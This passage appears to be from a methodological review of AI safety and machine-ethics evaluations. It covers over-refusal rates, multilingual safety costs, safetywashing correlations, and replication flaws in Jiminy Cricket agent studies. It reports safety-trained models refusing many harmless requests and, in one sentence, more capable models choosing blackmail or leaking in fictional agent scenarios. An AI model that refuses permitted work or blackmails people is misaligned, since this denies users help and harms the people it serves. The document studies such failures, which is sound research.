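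The abstract of *SAVeR²* claims both low over-refusal and undiminished reasoning. However, the 7B model's safety scores in the main results match those of the version that refuses 47.7% of the harmless requests, so the task scores beside them appear to belong to that version too. The main tables give no task scores for the version that refuses 22.3%, so readers can't tell whether one model achieves both results.

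Counting refusals misses answers that comply but leave out useful information. Yoon and colleagues tried to capture these too by comparing four models with copies from which the refusal behaviour had been removed. GPT-5-mini judged their answers to harmless requests that sounded risky. *Safety Cost* is the copy's win rate, so a value of 50% means the two are equally useful. On the test with requests close to the borderline, refusals explained most of the *Safety Cost*. On the other two tests, refusal rates hardly differed in most cases, and its judgments depended mainly on how practical and complete the answers were.

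The name "Safety Cost" can mislead because most values are below 50%, meaning that the judge preferred the safety-trained model. For Gemma-3 in English, the average is 17.5%. On the borderline requests, this model refused 22 out of 100 and its copy refused none, yet the copy's win rate was only 24%. If the judge counted the refusals as losses, the copy won almost none of the other comparisons. The copy may give worse answers. It also scored slightly lower than the original on ordinary multilingual tests, although the table's caption describes the difference as a loss due to safety training. Using a weakened copy as the reference understates how much safety training reduces performance.

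### Losses confined to some languages

Yoon and colleagues were mainly interested in whether users of different languages bear the same cost. They translated 300 requests into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai and compared each language with English (averages are own calculations from the paper's results):

| Model | Safety Cost, English | Safety Cost, other languages | Difference | Difference with answers of similar length |
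|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

According to the abstract, non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost. That is true of Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, but Llama-3.3 shows almost no difference and Qwen3 shows the reverse. Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's result to its safety behaviour being triggered less often outside English. If so, people who use Qwen3 in other languages get more useful answers partly because they get less protection.

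The paper gives no error bars for these differences. Based on the number of requests, a 95% interval would extend about 6 points either side (own calculation, treating the comparisons as independent). The differences for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 are larger than that. They shrink to +6.2 and −0.1 points on ordinary requests that don't sound risky, which supports the view that the differences arise mostly on requests that trigger safety behaviour. The judge's decisions agreed reasonably well with those of native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese.

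An English-only average would have hidden this pattern, just as the five-test average for SAVeR² hides the loss in programming. A paper can avoid this by reporting the largest loss on any language or task next to the average.

### Slower and dearer answers

Safety measures also use computing time. Ordinary training on safety examples took Sun, Zhang and colleagues 1 hour 49 minutes. It took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection added, and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples mixed in instead. Huang and colleagues needed about 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and 15 for SafeChain, whose long reasoning takes more time to process.

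Developers pay these costs once, but they pay for longer answers every time someone uses the model. SAVeR² trains the model to assess the safety of every request, including harmless ones, before it turns to the task. External filters that check a model's output also add a delay. A complete account of the tax would therefore include the average number of tokens (short pieces of text) per answer and the waiting time, both measured on ordinary requests. Longer answers can also bias measurements of usefulness. In English, the median length of answers from Gemma-3's copy was 71% of the original's, and a judge that rewards completeness may have favoured the longer ones.

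### What system cards can establish

Companies describe the tests they ran on a new model in a *system card* or *model card*. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, drew on these cards to audit ten leading models and found no broad safety test procedure that companies applied consistently to all ten. Companies choose their own tests, judges and reporting conventions, and differ in how many attempts they allow. A refusal rate of 2% in one card and 4% in another may therefore reflect different requests rather than different models. Ulurmak and Kurban treat a card as good evidence of the procedure a company says it followed, but not as independent evidence that its model is safer than others.

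A model card that describes only the finished model can't establish an alignment tax, because that requires a comparison with a version that lacks the safety training. Yoon and colleagues point out that companies withhold their "helpful-only" versions, which they train to be useful without safety data. Companies have good reasons not to release these models, but they could publish the models' scores. For each test, a card could list the scores of the helpful-only and final versions, along with the false-refusal rate and answer length. Even the helpful-only version might not be a perfect reference, since it may have had some safety training at an earlier stage.

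Studies often fail to report uncertainty as well. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Whether safety scores measure something apart from capability

A more capable model may score higher on a safety test because it understands the questions better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named their paper after the practice of presenting general improvements as progress in safety. They proposed a simple check:

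1. Collect the scores of many models on tests of general capability, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differ most. This is the capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability and by the safety test, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

The third step uses Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. Ren and colleagues treat values below 0.40 as low.

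They also note that capability tests correlate with one another at 0.68 on average. Correlations with the capability score tend to be higher than that, because it combines many tests and is less noisy than any single one, so comparing MT-Bench with the 0.68 figure makes it look closer to general capability than an ordinary capability test. The capability score accounts for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, which implies that a typical capability test correlates with it at about 0.84 (own calculation). MT-Bench is slightly below that level and Chatbot Arena is well below it. The conclusion that MT-Bench largely measures capability still stands, but the case is weaker for Chatbot Arena.

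A low correlation doesn't make a safety test good, as Ren and colleagues also stress. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero too.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four tests of AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether each is unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge results and capability, measured by MMLU, depended on the scoring method. It was 0.71 for *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for *specificity*, the share of safe records that the model recognises as safe. The correlation for specificity had been 0.85 in the first nine models, so its apparent link with capability nearly disappeared as the researchers added more.

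Another early finding disappeared in the same way. Among seven models, those that did better on R-Judge specificity tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, which looks like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, it was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A rough 95% confidence interval for the original result is −0.94 to +0.22 (own calculation).

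The relationship between capability and safety was also inconsistent. Models with higher MMLU and GPQA scores completed more customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but chose blackmail or leaking more often in fictional scenarios, where the correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −0.44. With 40 models, that correlation weakened to −0.16, but the data are too uncertain to establish that it really changed.

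A model can also get a good safety score by labelling too much as unsafe or by failing at tasks. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so incompetence can raise the score. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst specificity (the share of safe records correctly labelled safe) on R-Judge.

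### When safety and capability rise together

A developer cannot conclude that safety training left capability intact just because a new model is both safer and more capable than the last. If scores on the safety test tend to rise with capability, both scores would probably have risen without any safety work. As a hypothetical example, suppose that among existing models, a 10-point lead in capability goes with a 6-point lead on the safety test. If a new model gains 10 points in capability and 7 in safety, only 1 point of the safety gain is more than its capability would predict. The safety training might even have lowered capability by several points, with better pretraining making up the difference.

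The prediction's reliability depends on the set of models used to make it, and the results of Wang and colleagues show how much it can change between nine models and 20. Subtracting the prediction is also wrong for some purposes. If a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, its users are safer, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues instead ask whether a technique improves safety more than ordinary progress would.

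Comparing the same model before and after safety training largely avoids the need for a prediction. In the 14B version of SAVeR², the average safety score rose from 60.8 to 94.3, and the average task score from 73.4 to 73.8. (The table prints the first safety average as 65.8, but its columns average 60.8.) Such a small change in capability can't plausibly explain the rise in safety. But more frequent refusals could explain part of it, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on tests containing only harmful requests. The model's false-refusal rate would show how much of the gain came from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

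## Replicating results and comparing them across studies

Developers choosing between two ethics interventions will often find them in separate papers, and they usually can't compare the numbers because few machine ethics teams share a test setting. The Jiminy Cricket benchmark is an exception, with at least six studies using it. But those studies changed the games, the harm score and the training, so sharing a benchmark does not guarantee comparable results.

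### Six studies on one benchmark

Hendrycks and colleagues, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues produced three of the six. The other three tested these methods:

- MorAL lets an agent imitate the best of its own past playthroughs, with an added moral objective. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Stay Moral and Explore*, combined a policy for the task with a moral policy when choosing each command.
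- HuMAL learns an individual's values from a small amount of feedback. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, tested it with simulated and real people.
- MFT Patronus replaces the single immorality score with scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Sagar (2026), in *Patronus*, took these five categories from moral foundations theory in psychology.

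The table compares four of the studies on the choices that most affect comparability.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Ammanabrolu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Sagar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Games | 25, including Sherlock | 25, including Suspended | 5, but 3 per comparison | 5 |
| Maximum training steps | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Training seeds | Not stated | 5 | 3 | Not stated |
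| Harm score | Sum of severities, harm to others | Number of harmful acts, including harm to the agent itself | As in the 2021 study | "Vice" in five categories |
| Source of moral guidance | Classifier trained on everyday judgements | Delphi | The benchmark's labels | A language model's labels for events marked in the benchmark |
| Earlier ethics method | None | CMPS, apparently rerun | CMPS with oracle, rerun | CMPS, rerun |
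| CALM baseline | Run by the team | Apparently copied | Replaced by a different learning algorithm | Rerun |
| Code | Released | No link in the preprint | Released | Released |

*Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents*, a doctoral thesis by Shi (2025), also reports the results for MorAL and HuMAL. Its MorAL trade-off curves cover 15 games. The HuMAL test with real users had four participants and used only the beginning of Zork I. The main results for both methods are averages over the last 50 training episodes, as in the original study.

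### Which numbers can be compared

CALM's average harm score is 3.13 in the original study and 2.35 in the main results of Ammanabrolu and colleagues, but the agent didn't improve. Replacing Sherlock with Suspended raises the average slightly, to 3.17, and the new way of counting harm then lowers it to 2.35.

Readers who miss this change could compare GALAD's 1.26 with the original 1.90 for CMPS and conclude that GALAD does 34% less harm. On the same scale, the difference is 15% (own calculations). Ammanabrolu and colleagues also report results on the original scale in their appendix, so readers can compare the two studies on the 24 games they share.

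Neither harm score can be reliably converted into the other. Averaged over all games, the count of harmful acts is 74% to 76% of the severity-weighted score for each of the five main agents. For CMPS in individual games, however, it ranges from 55% in Zork II to 100% in Enchanter (own calculations).

Which results can be compared also depends on where the agents get their moral guidance. Hendrycks and colleagues intended the benchmark's labels for evaluation only, because such dense feedback would be unavailable in most real settings. Li and colleagues trained their agents on these labels, which they reduced to "moral" or "immoral". This is a reasonable way to study how an agent should use a perfect moral signal, and they compared their method with CMPS plus oracle, which has the same information. Their results should not be ranked against those of GALAD or ordinary CMPS, which have to infer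 what is harmful without the labels.

Sagar used a language model to produce new labels, but only for events already marked in the benchmark. The agent therefore received information about which events were morally relevant, while CMPS had to classify every command from its wording. The study also scored the agents with the same labels that guided the new method. The vice score per percent of progress was 0.03 for MFT Patronus with equal weights for all five categories, 0.09 for CALM and 0.10 for CMPS. An oracle would have been a fairer comparison than CMPS. In the original study, the oracle did 95% less harm than CALM in the same five games and had a 12% higher task score (own calculations).

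The penalties also differed, although both methods set γ to 10. With equal weights of 0.2, violating one moral category lowers a command's Q-value by only 2. This divides the command's odds of being chosen by about 7, whereas the penalty of 10 in CMPS divides them by about 22,000 (own calculations).

| Results to compare | Harm score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues with the main results of Ammanabrolu and colleagues | No | Yes, in 24 games |
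| Hendrycks and colleagues with the appendix of Ammanabrolu and colleagues | Yes, in 24 games | Yes, in 24 games |
| CMPS with oracle and the agents of Li and colleagues | Only within the curves of the 2024 study | Only within those curves |
| Hendrycks and colleagues with Sagar | No | Roughly, in five games |

### Baselines taken from earlier papers

Researchers can compare a new method with figures copied from an earlier paper. This saves a lot of computing and avoids the risk of running someone else's method badly. But the earlier figures may come from different software, games or numbers of random seeds, so readers need to know which figures are copied.

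CALM's task scores in the GALAD preprint match those in the original paper to two decimal places in all 24 shared games. Its harm scores in the appendix match in 23 of these games and differ by 0.01 in Seastalker. Five new training runs would be very unlikely to agree this closely with the original results. By contrast, the task scores for CMPS match in only one game, Infidel, where every trained agent in both papers scores 0.38%.

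This suggests that Ammanabrolu and colleagues copied CALM's results. The likely source is the other version of the original paper, which includes Suspended and gives CALM the same average harm score of 3.17. However, the caption of their main table describes each experiment as an average of five independent runs and reports significance tests between agents. These tests require the spread between runs, so if the team copied CALM's average, they would also have needed its individual results.

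Another repetition affects CMPS+, the equal-data baseline. Its task scores are identical to CALM's in the last five games of the table:

| Game | CALM | CMPS | CMPS+ | GALAD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wishbringer | 5.04% | 5.09% | 5.04% | 5.21% |
| Witness | 9.22% | 8.58% | 9.22% | 9.91% |
| Zork I | 5.32% | 5.07% | 5.32% | 5.22% |
| Zork II | 2.54% | 4.01% | 2.54% | 2.38% |
| Zork III | 12.19% | 11.08% | 12.19% | 11.96% |

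CMPS+ has a morality classifier and different training data from CALM, so five exact matches in a row would be a remarkable coincidence. The two agents also have identical harm scores for Zork II and Zork III in the appendix, but different ones in the main results. The tables suggest that some of CALM's figures ended up in the CMPS+ column, but don't show how.

GALAD's claimed 4% improvement in task performance is measured against CMPS+, which earns 38% of its total score in these five games. Without them, GALAD averages 2.95% and CMPS+ 2.81%, a 5% lead for GALAD. GALAD's lead over all 25 games would disappear if the correct CMPS+ scores in the five games were 0.66 percentage points higher on average. When the team ran CMPS again, its score in a typical game moved by 0.52 points, but some games went up and others down (own calculations). An average rise of 0.66 points is therefore possible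 but not likely. The claim of 25% less harm is unaffected because it uses CMPS as the baseline.

These observations come from a May 2022 preprint. Ammanabrolu and colleagues repeated the 4% and 25% claims in the abstract of the published version. The figures in the tables may have changed in the conference proceedings, so anyone relying on the matches should check those tables first.

### What repeated experiments found

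"Replication" can refer to three kinds of experiment. Rerunning the original code with the original settings tests whether it reproduces the published numbers. Reimplementing a method from its description tests whether the description is complete and whether the result depends on some unreported detail. Testing the method in a new setting shows whether the finding holds more widely, but if the result differs, it's hard to tell which change was responsible.

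The CMPS results of Ammanabrolu and colleagues are the closest to a direct repeat of the original experiment. The next table uses the 24 shared games and the original harm score (own averages):

| Agent | Harm, 2021 | Harm, 2022 | Task score, 2021 | Task score, 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NAIL | 2.58 | 3.23 | 0.85% | 1.00% |
| CALM | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.65% | 3.65% |
| CMPS | 1.91 | 1.92 | 3.70% | 3.56% |

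CMPS reproduced well on average. It did 40% less harm than CALM in the first study and 39% less in the second. Its task score was 1% above CALM's in the first study and 3% below it in the second, so both sets of results are consistent with a small gain or a small loss. But if both studies used the same CALM data, only the CMPS runs were repeated. An unusually harmful set of CALM runs would then have made CMPS look good both times.

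Scores in some games also changed more than the averages did. The harm score for CMPS fell from 2.39 to 1.56 in Cutthroats, which put it below CALM's score instead of above it, and rose from 1.99 to 2.55 in Trinity, which did the opposite. A finding about a single game therefore needs more support than a finding about the average.

Results for NAIL, the rule-based agent, reproduced much less well. Its harm score was 25% higher in the second study, and in Seastalker it rose from 1.60 to 7.55. All of NAIL's original harm scores are multiples of 0.2. An average of five whole numbers always is, so Hendrycks and colleagues may have played only one episode from each of the five starting points. Even a baseline that needs little compute can give unreliable results if it plays too few episodes.

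The two papers' oracles also have different harm scores, although both teams penalised harmful commands by 10 and used the benchmark's labels to identify them. In the 24 shared games, the oracle version of CMPS has a harm score of 0.14 and the oracle version of GALAD has a score of 0.50 (own calculations). The agents choose from different sets of proposed commands, which may explain some of the gap. An oracle's score therefore cannot be used as a lower limit on harm for every agent in the benchmark.

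Sagar tested CALM and CMPS in a new setting, with fewer training steps and new labels. The three studies share five games: Zork I, Zork III, Hitchhiker, Cutthroats and Enchanter. In those games, they found the following changes from CALM to CMPS (the first two rows and all percentages are own calculations):

| Study | Harm measure | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2.46 to 2.06 (−16%) | 6.24% to 6.86% (+10%) |
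| Ammanabrolu and colleagues | 2.46 to 1.85 (−25%) | 6.24% to 5.78% (−7%) |
| Sagar | Net vice 2.7 to 2.3 (−15%) | 6.55% to 5.00% (−24%) |

Net vice is the amount by which an agent's vices exceed its virtues. CMPS behaved better than CALM in all three studies, although the studies used two different measures of harm. Its effect on the task score ranged from a gain of a tenth to a loss of nearly a quarter. In the 2026 study, progress fell by more than harm did, so CMPS had slightly more vice per percent of progress than CALM.

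The three results may still be compatible. With only five games, a 95% interval for the change in the original study runs from a loss of 1.1 percentage points to a gain of 2.3 (own calculation). The loss of 1.55 points in the 2026 study falls just outside this range but is also uncertain. The shorter training could also have hurt CMPS more than CALM. The repeated experiments therefore support more strongly the claim that CMPS reduces harm than the claim that it leaves task performance intact.

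Li and colleagues provide further evidence that how many points a moral constraint loses depends on the agent. They used an algorithm called soft actor-critic, in which one network chooses actions and others estimate their value. In Zork I and Witness, the agent with no moral constraint earned more points than the constrained agent and did more harm. In Suspect, they reported equal scores for the two agents. The constrained agent used the benchmark's own labels, so an inaccurate classifier can't explain the lost points.

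They also ran CMPS plus oracle with penalties of 5 and 10, and the amount of harm depended noticeably on which penalty they used. Their own method, which adjusts the penalty during training, was less sensitive to the starting penalty. Each of their four comparisons shows Zork I, Witness and a third game, which is Suspect in one comparison, Seastalker in another and Moonmist in the other two. Results for all five games in every comparison would have shown whether the conclusions depended on the choice of third game.

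### What checklists and incentives achieve

Many conferences ask authors to complete a reproducibility checklist. Li and colleagues' paper ends with the one they completed for a 2024 statistics and machine learning conference. They answered "Yes" to having included the code, data and instructions for their main results, all the training details, a definition of their error bars and a description of their computing equipment.

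The checklist is useful. The paper links to its code, lists the main learning rates and batch sizes, and explains what its error bands show. But a "Yes" on the checklist doesn't guarantee that the information is in the paper. The main text doesn't describe the computing equipment or give the value of β, the harm limit in the agents' objective, which helps determine how many points they give up. Released code may fill such gaps, but readers then have to search it for the right setting.

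The checklist has no questions about several choices that affect a comparison:

- whether the team reran each baseline or copied its results
- whether the agents trained on labels intended for evaluation
- how the team chose the games that it plotted
- whether every method received the same data and tuning

Authors could answer these in a few sentences, and reviewers could check most of the answers against the tables.

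Authors also have reasons not to make the strongest comparison. Rerunning a rival method with the same number of seeds may take as much computing time as running their own. The better they tune the rival, the smaller their own improvement looks. A paper whose only finding is that an old method still works is also harder to present as new. How strongly these incentives affect machine ethics papers is an open question.

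The claims for MorAL and HuMAL became more modest in Shi's later thesis, where there was less need to compete. In their conference abstract, Shi and colleagues wrote that MorAL "improves task performance" in various games. The thesis abstract describes the same line of work as "maintaining competitive task effectiveness". The claim for HuMAL also changed from improving task performance to maintaining it. This may only be a change of wording, but maintaining performance is a weaker claim than improving it. The thesis also had room for an appendix that reproduces CALM and an older agent for a separate chapter on game performance.

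### A fairer comparison from algorithmic fairness

Research on algorithmic fairness has had a similar problem with baselines. In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a simple way to equalise a classifier's error rates between groups of people. The classifier gives each person a score, such as an estimated chance of repaying a loan, and the method chooses a separate cut-off for each group. Researchers call this method *postprocessing* because it works on a finished model. Many researchers later introduced more elaborate methods and claimed that these performed better.

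In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Cruz and Hardt tested these claims and identified two errors in earlier comparisons. Researchers had compared methods built on different underlying models and had compared results at different levels of fairness.

Suppose a new method lowers a model's accuracy from 82% to 80% when it adjusts for fairness, and postprocessing lowers a weaker model's accuracy from 79% to 77%. Both adjustments reduce accuracy by two points, so the new method's three-point lead in final accuracy comes entirely from its stronger starting model.

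Cruz and Hardt put the methods on the same footing by solving this problem for each model:

maximise accuracy subject to error gap ≤ r

The error gap is the largest difference between groups in true positive or false positive rates, and r is the limit on that gap. At r = 0 the groups must have equal rates, and a larger r permits some inequality. Removing the limit is called *unprocessing*, which chooses the cut-offs that maximise accuracy without regard to fairness. This estimates how good the underlying model was before the fairness method constrained it. Researchers can then postprocess that model to any value of r and compare its accuracy with another method's at the same value.

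After thousands of model evaluations on several tabular datasets, Cruz and Hardt found that the Pareto front from postprocessing matched or did better than every other method they could feasibly test. Postprocessing, the old baseline, had looked weak mainly because earlier papers compared it with methods that used a better underlying model or a different fairness target.

The GALAD study shows how the two rules would apply to text-game agents. CMPS+ has the same game data as GALAD, so it nearly satisfies the first rule. But it commits 2.16 harmful acts per episode and GALAD commits 1.26, so their task scores were measured at different levels of harm. To satisfy the second rule, the team could lower the threshold of the CMPS+ classifier until that agent also commits 1.26 harmful acts per episode, and then compare task scores. The stricter classifier would probably lower CMPS+'s task score,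 which would widen GALAD's lead.

The first rule also calls for comparing GALAD with a CALM agent trained on the same data, a comparison the GALAD study lacks. That CALM agent would be the equivalent of the unprocessed model.

However, unprocessing doesn't transfer easily to agents. Changing a classifier's cut-off changes its decisions but not the people it will classify next. If an agent commits a theft it would previously have avoided, it reaches situations it may never have encountered in training. Switching off a penalty after training doesn't recover the agent that would have developed without it, so researchers usually have to train that agent separately. Postprocessing also requires each person's group label, and the equivalent for an agent would require reliable moral labels for its actions, which are rarely available outside a test bed. A dataset can contain thousands of people,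 whereas Jiminy Cricket has 25 games, so matched comparisons between agents will be much less precise.

### The smallest useful data release

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by publishing a small file of results with each paper. It needs one row for every combination of agent, setting, game, starting point and seed, with these columns:

| Data in each row | What other researchers could do with it |
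|---|---|
| Points at the start, points at the end and the game's maximum | Pool or average the starting points |
| Harmful acts at each severity, with harm to others and to the agent kept separate | Calculate either harm score, or use their own weights |
| Number of episodes and commands | Check whether an agent did less harm by doing less |
| Who ran the agent, and with which version of the games and labels | Recognise copied baselines and changed test conditions |

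The scores can be averages over the final episodes of each run. The file should include scores for the random agent and the unchanged agent, run under the same conditions as the new method. Readers can use the random agent's scores to calculate retained performance and the unchanged agent's scores to estimate how much the intervention reduces performance in each game. A later team could also use the unchanged agent's scores to check whether its own version of the baseline works properly.

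For a Jiminy Cricket study with five seeds, each agent takes up 625 rows. Six agents (a new method at four strengths, the unchanged agent and a random agent) would take up 3,750 rows, or less than half a megabyte at 100 characters per row (own calculations). Anyone who wants to test the method in new games or look for errors still needs the code. But a team with only the code might need up to 7,500 processor hours (own estimate) to recover a single agent's results, which it could start comparing at once if it had the file.
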